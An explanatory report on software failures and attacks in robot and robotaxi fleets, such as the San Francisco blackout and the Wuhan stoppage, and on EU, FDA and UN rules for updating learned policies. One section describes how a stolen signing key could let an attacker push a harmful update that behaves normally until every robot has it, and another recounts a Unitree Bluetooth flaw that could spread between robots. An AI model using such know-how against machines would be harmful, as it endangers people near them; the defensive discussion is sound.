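In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m. The first lights failed at about noon and caused little trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level, answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m.

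The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, and many cars must have stopped more than once. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, says "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times.

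The city's records give a better idea of the harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, which took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides, because the suspension didn't move the cars already stopped in the road.

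A simple queue shows how such a jam can build up quickly. The numbers here are invented, because Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how many remote operators it has per car. Suppose 800 cars share a team that can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car needs an answer after every hour of driving, about 13 requests arrive per minute, which the team can easily handle. Now suppose a blackout raises this to one request after every ten minutes of driving. With no waiting, the cars would send 80 requests a minute, twice what the team can answer, so each car ends up waiting about ten minutes for every ten it drives. At any moment, about 400 cars are following their instructions but standing still.

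Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, also points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Attendants may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is hard if the system treats each car as a separate case.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. He is right that the company had too little capacity, but the cars' shared rule for when to ask for help also contributed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these confirmation checks during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. It also reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.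 A staged release would not have exposed the problem, because a single car asking for confirmation is harmless.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that its cars ask attendants less often. The second change should prevent the same queue, but it leaves more decisions to the driving software, so any weakness in how the cars handle dark junctions matters more.

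### Wuhan and the stoppages of 2026

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that some cars stood on overpasses and elevated roads, and that passengers were trapped for up to two hours.

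Police attributed the stop to a "system failure", which doesn't identify the cause. According to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, an automated message in one car gave a "network issue" as the reason. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication breakdown was more likely. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suggested that either a cloud fault or a software fault had triggered a "safe stop". The simultaneous stop suggests a fault in something the cars shared, but it doesn't show whether that fault was in the cloud or the software.

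Stopping is reasonable when one car on a quiet street can't determine how to proceed, but a hundred cars stopping together on elevated roads block traffic and the people coming to help. A safer design would let a car that loses its connection drive to the next place it can pull over, if its onboard computer still works.

After an outage at Baidu, China suspended new licences for driverless vehicles, which also stopped Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide from expanding, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

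San Francisco had two smaller stoppages later in the year. After the fireworks on 4 July, heavy traffic stranded dozens of Waymos in the Presidio, a large park. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, but no injuries were reported (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused service in the city during a storm after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

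### A fault in the policy or in a shared service

The remedy depends on whether the fault is in the policy or in a shared service. If the policy is at fault, the robot does the wrong thing even when every connection works, and a new version or a rollback may fix it. If a shared service fails, the policy may be working as designed when it stops and waits, in which case rolling it back won't help. The operator instead needs spare capacity, a second connection, or robots that can finish safely on their own.

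Waymo's trouble with roadworks belongs to the first kind. In June 2026 the company recalled some 3,900 cars, nearly its whole fleet, after at least 13 cases of cars driving into closed construction zones on freeways, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). The federal regulator said all the recalled cars had the fault (ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026)). A small rollout stage can easily miss failures this rare. If all the cars were equally exposed, a 1% stage over the same period would have had an 88% chance of having none of the 13 cases.

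Whatever Waymo changed after June didn't remove the hazard. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction zone. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California then banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides in every market (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Pausing in every market was a sensible response to a shared fault, since there was no obvious reason to expect the cars in Phoenix and Miami to recognise roadworks better than those in California.

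Robots that depend on central servers are more exposed to faults of the second kind. The 96 robots that packed phones received all their movements from six servers over one link, so if the link had failed, none of them would have received new movements. Smaller shared parts did fail during the run. When a computer ran out of memory, four robots stopped within two minutes of each other and didn't return before the run ended.

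The system contained such faults well by restarting the failed robot's control process and leaving the others running. In the ten minutes after a typical fault, the fleet completed 99% as many episodes as in the ten minutes before, and robots lost only 1.3% of their total time to faults. Yu and colleagues estimated that the fleet would have collected only 74% as many episodes if every fault had forced a ten-minute restart of the whole fleet. Separating the robots in this way protects a fleet from one broken robot or computer, but it doesn't help when all the robots receive the same bad policy.

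### The update channel as a target

Under centralised control, an attacker who obtained the signing key and access to the release system could send a harmful version to every robot, and the robots would accept it as genuine. Staging would give little protection, since the attacker could skip it or write a version that behaves normally until the whole fleet has it. Operators can make such an attack harder by keeping the key on a device with no network connection and requiring two people to approve each signature. They can also enforce speed and force limits in a separate controller that ordinary updates can't alter.

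The best-known security failure in commercial robots is a flaw in several robots from Unitree, a Chinese maker of four-legged robots and humanoids. Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed it on 20 September 2025. The flaw was in the Bluetooth function that owners use to connect a robot to Wi-Fi, and it gave an attacker within radio range complete control. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the researchers warned that an infected robot could find and take over others nearby without anyone's help. The attack could spread between robots with different owners and no common server, as long as they ran the same faulty software.

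Unitree replied on 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon (Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025)). Pandaily reports that the company also promised better management of permissions and said that its robots work offline by default, connecting to the internet only with the user's permission. Working offline protects a robot against attacks over the internet, but not against this one, which came over Bluetooth. A robot that stays offline also won't receive the fixes until its owner connects it or installs them by hand.

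Unitree owners faced a similar problem in August 2026, when the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to take complete control of the company's G1 EDU humanoid, one of them again starting over Bluetooth. Laflamme said Unitree had already patched a related check in its cloud service, which verifies that an account owns the robot it is trying to control. For the robots themselves, The Hacker News could not find any Unitree guidance that named a version with the fix (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026), so owners who wanted to update could not tell which version would make them safe.

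## Certifying workplace and home robots that keep changing

Certification normally applies to a product that stays the same. An inspector examines a sample machine and its paperwork, and the maker then builds more machines like it. If a fleet receives a new policy every week, the robots soon stop running the version the inspector tested. Engineers usually deal with this by dividing the robot into a small fixed part, which they certify, and a learned policy that can change because the fixed part can override it.

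### A fixed safety layer

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. A complex controller, in this case the learned policy, normally runs the robot. The design also includes a trusted controller, which may do little more than brake but is simple enough for engineers to analyse completely. A monitor checks the robot's position and speed many times a second and switches to the trusted controller while there is still time to prevent an accident.

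Suppose an arm is moving towards a shelf at 1 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². The monitor checks every hundredth of a second, and the policy might accelerate the arm at 5 m/s² until the next check. The arm could then need 12 cm to stop, so the monitor has to switch to braking at that distance. The calculation doesn't depend on how the policy was trained, so it holds for every later version as long as the sensors, brakes and load stay the same. An operator might need 30,000 clean episodes to show that a policy rarely causes harm, but wouldn't have to repeat them after each update to rule out this collision.

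Factory robots already use simpler versions of this idea. The main international standard for them is ISO 10218, whose current edition dates from 2025 and includes rules for people working near a moving arm. One method limits the arm's speed and force so that contact doesn't injure anyone. Another keeps the arm at least a distance *S* from people:

$$S = v_h(T_r+T_s) + v_rT_r + B + C$$

Here v_h is the person's walking speed, which designers usually take as 1.6 m/s, and v_r is the robot's speed. The system takes T_r to react and the robot takes T_s to stop, covering a braking distance *B*. *C* is an allowance for outstretched arms and sensor error. With a reaction time of 0.1 s, braking at 2.5 m/s² and an allowance of 0.2 m, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s has to stay at least 0.78 m from the person, and an arm moving at 2 m/s has to stay at least 2.64 m away. A separate safety controller can slow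 the arm as someone approaches, regardless of the policy's commands.

Even so, an update can make a robot more dangerous without touching the safety layer. For example, an update that teaches robots to lift 10 kg crates instead of 2 kg cartons can lengthen their braking distance. An update can also get robots into dangerous situations more often. Suppose the monitor misses one such situation in 10,000, and each of 1,000 robots gets into one a day. The fleet then averages one unprevented failure every ten days. If a more aggressive policy gets each robot into ten a day, the average rises to one failure every day. An operator should therefore count how often the safety layer steps in, and hold back an update that raises the count.

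### Falls and wrong medicines

Cutting the power makes most factory arms safe because their brakes lock the joints, but a humanoid that loses power falls over. If it weighs 60 kg and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 470 joules, as much as a 24 kg sack falling two metres. The trusted controller therefore has to keep the robot balanced while it steps back, kneels or sits, which requires working motors, sensors and computers. This makes the controller more complex, and in some humanoids it is itself a learned policy.

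Limits on speed, distance and grip force also can't stop a robot from handing a patient the wrong medicine, which could be dangerous. To prevent this, the safety layer would have to recognise the pill, the patient and the prescription, which usually requires a learned model and so brings back the original problem. Sometimes a simpler check is enough. For example, a robot could release a box only after an ordinary barcode scanner has matched it to the prescription. But engineers have to anticipate each such case, and a home contains a great many of them.

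*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, while fewer dealt with cybersecurity, standards or social effects. It also found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

### Unfinished standards for humanoids

The older standards don't fully cover industrial robots that have to balance. BSI, the British standards body, notes that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, doesn't apply in factories.

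ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. By June 2026 ISO was consulting its members on a committee draft, still an early stage. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier in the working group, describes a three-year timetable that began in July 2025, which points to publication in mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, also lists a planned European version.

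The standard will cover only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it won't apply to a humanoid that guides shoppers or folds laundry in a home. ISO 13482, which ISO is revising, may apply to such robots. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the proposed revision deals with hazard identification and risk assessment but sets no limits and proposes no test methods. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher, sees this as a problem because people and home robots interact in complicated ways.

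ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but China is planning mandatory ones. In December 2026 its industry ministry opened a consultation on plans for nine standards, including two on the mechanical and electrical safety of humanoids, according to Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026). A third standard, on ethics, would give every humanoid a unique, unalterable code and set duties for companies from development to recycling.

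### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It covers machines that a company builds for its own use as well as those it sells, so a company can't avoid it by operating its robots instead of selling them.

Most makers assess their own machines. They carry out a risk assessment, compile a technical file, declare that the machine meets the requirements and attach the CE mark. However, an independent assessor, called a *notified body*, must assess any system in the machine that uses machine learning to perform safety functions and shows "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It does not assess the rest of the robot. A safety function is one that reduces a risk and whose failure would raise that risk.

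If a learned vision system stops a robot arm when a person comes near and counts as self-evolving, a notified body has to assess it. The learned policy that moves the arm needs no such assessment if conventional software performs all the safety functions. This gives makers a good reason to build a fixed safety layer, but it also means no outsider has to examine the policy, even though it might choose the wrong medicine.

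For machines with self-evolving behaviour that work with some autonomy, the control system must not cause actions beyond the "defined task and movement space". A maker can enforce a movement space with measured boundaries, but a task is harder to define precisely. If the maker defines the task as restocking chilled goods, an update can't add mopping the floor, whereas a definition such as helping in a shop would allow almost any new behaviour. Mahler (2024) notes in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that users often choose the tasks and areas, and that a software update or a new arm may require wider limits. Mahler expects future standards to settle how this should work.

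Under the regulation, a humanoid should be allowed to kneel before it switches off, because an emergency stop must end the hazard as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks" and may trigger protective movements. Losing a network connection must not create a hazard either, which is important for robots whose policy runs on central servers.

Two rules on records help investigators. Robots must be able to keep a log of the safety software versions uploaded after the sale, for five years after each upload. Self-evolving systems must also be able to record how their safety software reached its decisions, and those records must be kept for one year. An inspector who starts work 14 months after an accident could therefore learn which safety software was running, but perhaps not why it failed to stop the robot's arm.

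The five-year log may leave out the learned policy if the policy isn't safety software. A separate rule requires machines to collect evidence of changes to their installed software, but it sets no period for keeping that evidence. The one-year and five-year records exist only to show authorities that a machine complies. Mahler notes that other laws might still require a company to disclose them, for example after an injury.

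Authorities can also request the source code of safety software if they need it to check compliance. This may help very little with a learned safety function, because the regulation defines source code as something humans can understand, and nobody can read a network's weights that way. The maker's account of its data, testing and validation would be more useful. The technical file should include this account "where appropriate" if sensor data control the safety-related operations.

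### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". A network that keeps learning on the robot clearly qualifies, but most robots run networks whose weights stay fixed between updates, and people disagree about whether those qualify.

Intertek's *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) argues that the requirement for outside assessment covers frozen networks, because their behaviour still came from learning and is therefore less predictable than conventional software. Intertek sells certification, so it would gain from a broad rule, but the argument has some support in the regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. Recital 54 of the adopted text, the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), justifies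 outside assessment partly by these systems' opacity and dependence on data, and a frozen network is just as opaque as one that is still learning.

The main counterargument comes from recital 55, which exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving" that only carries out certain programmed functions. A person detector with frozen weights can't learn while it works, and the word "self-evolving" suggests a system that changes itself. But nobody programmed the detector's responses one by one, so it doesn't clearly fit the exemption either.

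For a detector trained once and never changed, the narrow reading fits the word "self-evolving" better, but it is much less convincing for a fleet that keeps learning. Each of AgiBot's robots ran a fixed policy during an attempt, then loaded a new one trained partly on its own experience, without anyone approving the change. People beside the robot would face much the same risk if the training happened inside it. If only the onboard copy counted, a company could avoid outside assessment of a safety function by moving its training to a server. A company that tests and releases a new detector twice a year has a stronger case for calling it ordinary software.

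Official guidance hasn't settled the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that a draft chapter on AI safety functions still lacked full approval from its editorial group in October 2026. The European Commission confirmed in *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) that even the finished guide won't be binding.

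### Planned updates and substantial modifications

The people who drafted the regulation knew about updates. The reasons for the original proposal, reproduced by Taylor Wessing (2022), include the way software updates affect a machine's behaviour after it goes on the market. The old directive gave little guidance on which changes required a new assessment, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*. The new regulation defines a *substantial modification* as a change that meets all of these conditions:

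- Somebody makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine goes on the market or into use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The machine then needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the machine and has to carry out a new assessment. This seems to favour the maker, whose own planned updates are exempt, over a customer who retrains the policy. In practice, many customers' changes would be exempt too:

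| Change | Substantial modification? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The maker sends an update it planned before the sale | No | The original risk assessment should have covered it |
| The maker makes a planned change to a learned safety function with a type-examination certificate | No | The notified body must approve the change if it may affect compliance |
| A business retrains the policy, and the arm now needs a light curtain connected to its safety controller | Yes, if the maker did not foresee it | The business takes on the manufacturer's duties |
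| A business retrains the policy, and the robot needs no new protection of the listed kinds | No | This rule requires no new assessment |
| A business retrains the policy with the maker's own tool, within limits the maker set | Probably not | The maker's risk assessment should cover it |
| A private owner retrains a robot for personal use | Possibly | The owner doesn't take on the manufacturer's duties |

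(A light curtain is a row of light beams that stops a machine when something interrupts them.)

The last condition was designed for conventional machinery, with motors and guards. Retraining could make a robot swing cartons closer to people's heads without creating any need for a light curtain or a stronger frame. The risk would rise, but the change wouldn't count as a substantial modification. Recital 26 uses the broader phrase "new significant protective measures", which could include a lower speed limit, but a recital can only help to interpret an article and can't replace its wording.

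The larger uncertainty is when the maker has to have planned the update. Recital 32 supports reading the rule as requiring the plan to exist when the product goes on the market, because it asks makers to assess future software updates that are "foreseen when the machinery or related product is placed on the market". If a maker sells a robot for stocking shelves and two years later sends it a policy for cutting vegetables, the original assessment probably didn't cover knives. This reading is more sensible than accepting any update planned before it is sent, since a maker's own updates would then never count as substantial modifications. The four chapters of the Commission's guide that its expert group had endorsed by November 2026 don't deal with the question.

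Even when an update is exempt, makers must still correct a machine that they have reason to believe doesn't comply, and warn the authorities if it presents a risk. If a notified body has certified a type of machine, the maker must also tell that body about changes that may affect compliance and get additional approval. This clearly applies to new robots built with the changed function, but less clearly to updates for robots already in use. Most learned policies would have no certificate to review, because no notified body assessed them.

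This gives the company that writes the first risk assessment considerable control over later changes. It can describe its own future updates broadly and leave out retraining by customers. A customer who wants to retrain the robot then has to work out whether the change is substantial, probably without access to the data and tests needed to decide. A supplier that trains the policy for another company's robot has the same problem unless the robot maker planned for the supplier's updates. Contracts could help by requiring makers to state which kinds of retraining their assessment covers.

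### The 2026 Digital Omnibus

A robot with a learned safety function could also have come under the high-risk rules of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's first annex. Most of the Act's requirements therefore no longer apply to machinery directly, although the Act can still classify such a system as high-risk.

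The Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* lists the provisions the Commission must reflect, including the AI Act's rules on risk management, data quality, human oversight, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery standards for high-risk AI are available, makers can follow AI Act standards to show that they comply.

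The aim is to avoid making a company assess the same safety component under two laws. This is reasonable, since both laws require records and human oversight in slightly different terms. The move also doesn't delay protection, because the AI Act's own rules for these products start on the same date. But for more than 18 months after January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will apply without the additional AI requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the effect of these requirements will depend on what the Commission writes.

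Even then, the new requirements may not apply to most learned policies. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), written before the Omnibus, classify AI in a product as high-risk if the AI is a safety component or is itself a regulated product, and the product is of a kind that normally requires third-party assessment.

The first condition is broad enough to include AI whose failure could injure someone even if its purpose has nothing to do with safety, such as a system that times lift doors. A robot's movement policy could easily meet this condition, but it will usually fail the second if conventional software handles the safety functions.

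### Which home robots the rules cover

The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that come under EU rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner is a clear example. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a home humanoid.

The Commission's guide to the old directive, which had a similar exclusion, described household appliances as equipment for housekeeping, such as washing, cleaning and cooking. A humanoid sold only to do housework could fit that description, so its maker has a plausible argument for exclusion. A court might well reject it, because lawmakers had products like washing machines in mind, and a walking machine with two strong arms has very different hazards. The argument is weaker for a robot that also helps someone out of bed, since that goes beyond housekeeping.

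If the argument succeeded, the robot would still have to be safe, but its maker could assess that itself. According to the European Commission's draft, the radio equipment rules allow this without a notified body or compulsory use of harmonised standards. The AI Act's high-risk rules would then probably not apply either, because they depend on a requirement for outside assessment. EU consumer safety law would cover risks that the other rules miss, but it requires no approval before sale. A humanoid working around children could therefore get less outside checking than the same model in a factory.

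The regulation also excludes equipment made specifically for amusement parks, but a general-purpose humanoid that performs in one wouldn't necessarily be exempt. Research machines are excluded only if they were specially built for temporary use in laboratories, so a humanoid isn't exempt just because a university buys it. Driverless cars have their own approval system.

### Approving changes in advance

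Medical regulators faced a similar problem with AI software that companies wanted to retrain after sale. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. The FDA's guidance divides the plan into three parts:

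1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the company expects to make. It also states whether they will be automatic, and whether every device will get the same version.
2. The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it against fixed criteria and release it.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes together.

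The FDA's 2019 discussion paper gives the example of intensive-care software that raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The company could plan to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more real emergencies. A new claim to predict emergencies 15 minutes ahead would fall outside the plan and need a new review. The FDA has also applied the idea to real products. In 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, along with a plan for future changes.

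For a restocking robot, the description might allow better grasps on cartons up to 5 kg but no new tasks. The protocol could require tests at every kind of site, a limit on near misses and a staged release. The impact assessment would have to consider unusual sites, such as a shop whose freezer door opens the opposite way from most.

The AI Act's equivalent rule is simpler. When a high-risk system keeps learning after sale, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The rule makes clear when the planning has to happen, which the Machinery Regulation leaves uncertain.

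| | FDA plan | AI Act | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the company plans changes | In its application to the FDA | In the first assessment and technical documentation | Not specified, but recital 32 points to the first risk assessment |
| Who checks the plan | The FDA | A notified body if one takes part, otherwise the provider | A notified body if one takes part, otherwise the manufacturer |
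| What triggers a new assessment | A significant change outside the plan | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a change of purpose | An unplanned change that raises risk and requires certain physical or protective measures |

The strongest reason to approve plans in advance is that the company has to commit to a pass mark before it knows which version it will want to release, so it can't lower the standard for a version that has just narrowly failed. Advance approval also takes far less work, because an outsider reviews the tests once instead of reviewing every weekly update.

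A plan still needs careful limits. If it lets each version's success rate fall up to one percentage point below the previous version's, 20 updates could lower the rate by 20 points without breaking the rule. The plan should therefore compare each new version with both the latest version and the one the regulator first approved. Plans also work better for narrow improvements than for general-purpose robots, whose makers want to add tasks they haven't yet thought of. Those additions should need a new review.

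EU machinery law already has a route that could work similarly. Under *full quality assurance*, a notified body approves and monitors the company's system for designing, making and testing its products. For a fleet, that system could include the release gate. But makers have to use a notified body only for certain categories of machine, which usually don't include robots with a learned policy and conventional safety functions.

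The Omnibus also does not clearly bring the AI Act's approach to planned changes into machinery law. The list of provisions the Commission must reflect leaves out the article that exempts such changes, but it includes the AI Act's documentation rules, which call for a description of any planned changes. The Commission could build on those rules by requiring makers to specify the changes, the tests and the limits before the first sale.

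## Approving, monitoring and recalling driverless-vehicle software

Driverless cars fall outside the machinery rules, and authorities have more chances to act on their software. Authorities can approve a type of car before it goes on sale, review updates, limit where the cars drive, and require a repair when a fault appears. The European Union and Japan rely mainly on approval, the US federal government on recalls, and California on permits. China requires companies to file their updates with the government.

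### How UN Regulation 156 handles updates

In the EU and Japan, a carmaker needs *type approval*. A government authority examines a sample vehicle and its documents, and every later car of that type has to match. Software updates cause the same problem for approved cars as for certified robots. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, is the main regulation addressing this problem for cars. The EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024.

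The authority doesn't inspect every update. It audits the carmaker's *software update management system*, the procedures for preparing, checking, recording and delivering updates, and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. The carmaker has to show that it can:

- identify every software version and check which one a car has;
- work out which cars should get an update, and whether it suits their hardware;
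- judge whether the update affects anything the authority approved, or any other system the car needs to drive safely;
- record each update's purpose, its effects and the tests behind it.

The car must accept only genuine updates. If an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to return to the previous version or reach a safe state. This second rule covers only installation, so it doesn't apply to an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive worse.

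Inspectors can check a car against its approval by reading an identifier called an RXSWIN, where X is the number of a UN regulation, as in R79SWIN for steering under Regulation 79. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance, has its own section on software identification. Each identifier covers all the software relevant to one approval, even if it runs on several computers. The carmaker has to change the identifier only when an update leads to an extended or new approval, so two cars with the same identifier can have different software. An investigator who wants to know exactly what software a car was running when it crashed needs the carmaker's more detailed records.

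The carmaker also makes the first decision on whether an update requires a review of the approval. If the update changes the approved performance or its supporting documents, the carmaker must notify the authority, which can accept that the car still complies or ask for more tests. A change to when the car brakes in an emergency probably requires notification, but a new music player does not.

Retrained networks are harder to classify because nobody can tell from the new weights which behaviours have changed. According to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rule-making documents, a UN paper on AI in cars states that regulated safety systems don't learn continuously on the road, and that retraining produces a new version that needs new validation and assessment and a controlled update under Regulation 156. AgiBot's loop, with a new policy every 50 training steps and no test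 in between, would not be acceptable on this view. But a carmaker could still do the assessment itself and conclude that the update doesn't affect the approval, in which case the authority might not look at the update until the next audit.

The problem gets worse if one network handles everything from reading camera images to choosing how to steer. In October 2026 Japan proposed that UN experts examine these *end-to-end* systems, because it is hard to understand their decisions, reproduce their mistakes or find the cause of a crash (GlobalAutoRegs). Regulation 156 works best when engineers can say that an update affects the brakes but not the steering. Any retraining of an end-to-end system could affect both.

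### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum that sets technical rules for vehicles approved two texts on automated driving that share most of their technical content but differ in legal force. UN Regulation 185 will bind the countries that apply it, and they will recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each member decides whether and how to adopt it, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

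The formal notice of Regulation 185 from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation should take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* that it was expected to enter into force in about a month, but it had not done so by early December.

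Both texts cover systems that do all the driving within an *operational design domain*, a stated set of conditions such as certain roads, speeds and weather. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the texts rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks.

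The *safety management system* is how the company finds risks, assigns responsibility for them and learns from incidents. An authority audits it. The *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough for its stated use. A company might claim that its cars stop for school buses and stay stopped. It would then explain how the software recognises a bus, and support the claim with simulations, track tests and recordings from real roads. The authority can reject a weak argument. It can also run its own tests to confirm the results, but isn't required to.

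This approach suits software that keeps changing better than a fixed test does, since a company can train a car to pass a known test. An update may also undermine old evidence even if the written safety argument stays the same. If a retrained network recognises school buses differently, last year's track tests were run on software the cars no longer use. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) supports combining a management system with a safety case because, it says, safety claims have to remain valid as the software changes.

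The carmakers' lobby group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), warns that heavy documentation could freeze designs and slow improvements. It also wants companies to be able to make small changes to operating conditions without full recertification. Both concerns are fair, because a fix for a dangerous fault shouldn't wait months for paperwork. But companies shouldn't be free to call any change small. Adding a street is usually minor, while adding freeways exposes the car to new hazards at much higher speeds.

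### A standard without a number

Driverless vehicles must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports and the Alliance disagree about most of the regime, but both object that nobody has defined how to measure this.

A company could compare its crash rate with that of all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, or compare its vehicles' response to each dangerous situation with what an alert, sober driver would have done. A fleet could easily pass the first comparison and fail the second. Under a proposal for the accompanying guidance, companies should explain their method of comparison, and no single approach is presumed better (GlobalAutoRegs). In practice, the company will propose the benchmark and the authority will decide whether to accept it.

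The Alliance also objects to the rule that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", because no car can avoid every crash. It prefers a general test of unreasonable risk, which is more realistic but even vaguer as a criterion for releasing software. An engineer couldn't use either wording to decide whether to release an update that prevents ten minor crashes but causes one serious one.

The guidance will not create new duties, and the forum is due to consider adopting it in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026)). Changes to the rules themselves will take longer, with interim proposals due from the drafting group by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs).

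### What companies have to report

Once the cars are on the road, the UN texts call for prompt notice of critical events, short-term reports on critical and significant events, and periodic reports on wider trends. The thresholds include whether someone needed medical attention and whether a vehicle had to be towed.

The Alliance says these thresholds would include trivial cases, such as a person who buys a bandage at a pharmacy or a car that can't drive because of a broken sensor. Its point about towing is reasonable, since a robotaxi with one cracked sensor may need a tow truck when an ordinary car could still be driven. The European Commission has proposed more objective criteria, including how sharply a vehicle's speed changes in the impact.

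A more serious weakness of injury and towing thresholds is that they miss dangerous driving that harms nobody. A car that passes a stopped school bus just after the last child has crossed causes no injury and needs no tow. Under the UN texts, a company may still have to report the incident as a performance problem that poses an unreasonable risk, but that category's boundaries are unsettled. One proposed edit to the guidance would delete its references to reduced safety margins and to exceeding a threshold for overall exposure to hazards (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). With that edit, if an update cut every car's following distance from 40 m to 22 m, the operator could more easily justify not reporting it until there was a crash.

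Under another proposal, companies must analyse every reportable event but don't have to carry out every corrective action they identify before closing the event (GlobalAutoRegs). This is sensible, because a change that prevents one kind of error can cause another. The authority should still be able to see which corrective actions a company rejected, and why.

The Commission also wants companies to track *leading indicators*, which measure danger before anyone gets hurt. Its researchers tested two on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of human drivers. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, where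 chance would give 50%. These are good results, but robotaxis make different mistakes from people, so the indicators need testing on robotaxi data too.

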